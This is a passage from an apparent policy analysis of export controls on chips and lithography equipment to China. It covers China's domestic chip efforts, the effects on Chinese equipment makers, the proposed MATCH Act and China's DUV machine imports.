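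China began building its own chip industry before the main American controls, although opponents of a ban argue that it forces the rival to do so. SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, was founded in 2002, and the country's recruitment drive for chip experts abroad dates from 2019, three years before those controls. China has also refused chips it could have bought. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Similarly, China kept developing its WS-10 engine even though Russia was willing to sell it the AL-31.

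The objection is much stronger for chip-making machines, because controls have changed what Chinese factories buy. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive called domestic lithography machines "only theoretically usable" and said no manufacturer had dared to switch one on. Since then, restrictions on foreign equipment have brought large orders to Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools, giving them the kind of production experience that mattered most for jet engines. Lithography companies hope for the same.

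However, each machine the Netherlands exports gives China both production capacity and a design to take apart and study. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, is intended to stop the remaining sales of immersion machines. It would cost ASML income and give Yuliangsheng more willing customers. But China imported an average of 45 DUV machines a year between 2021 and 2024, and its own industry would need nine years to make 45 at its present output.
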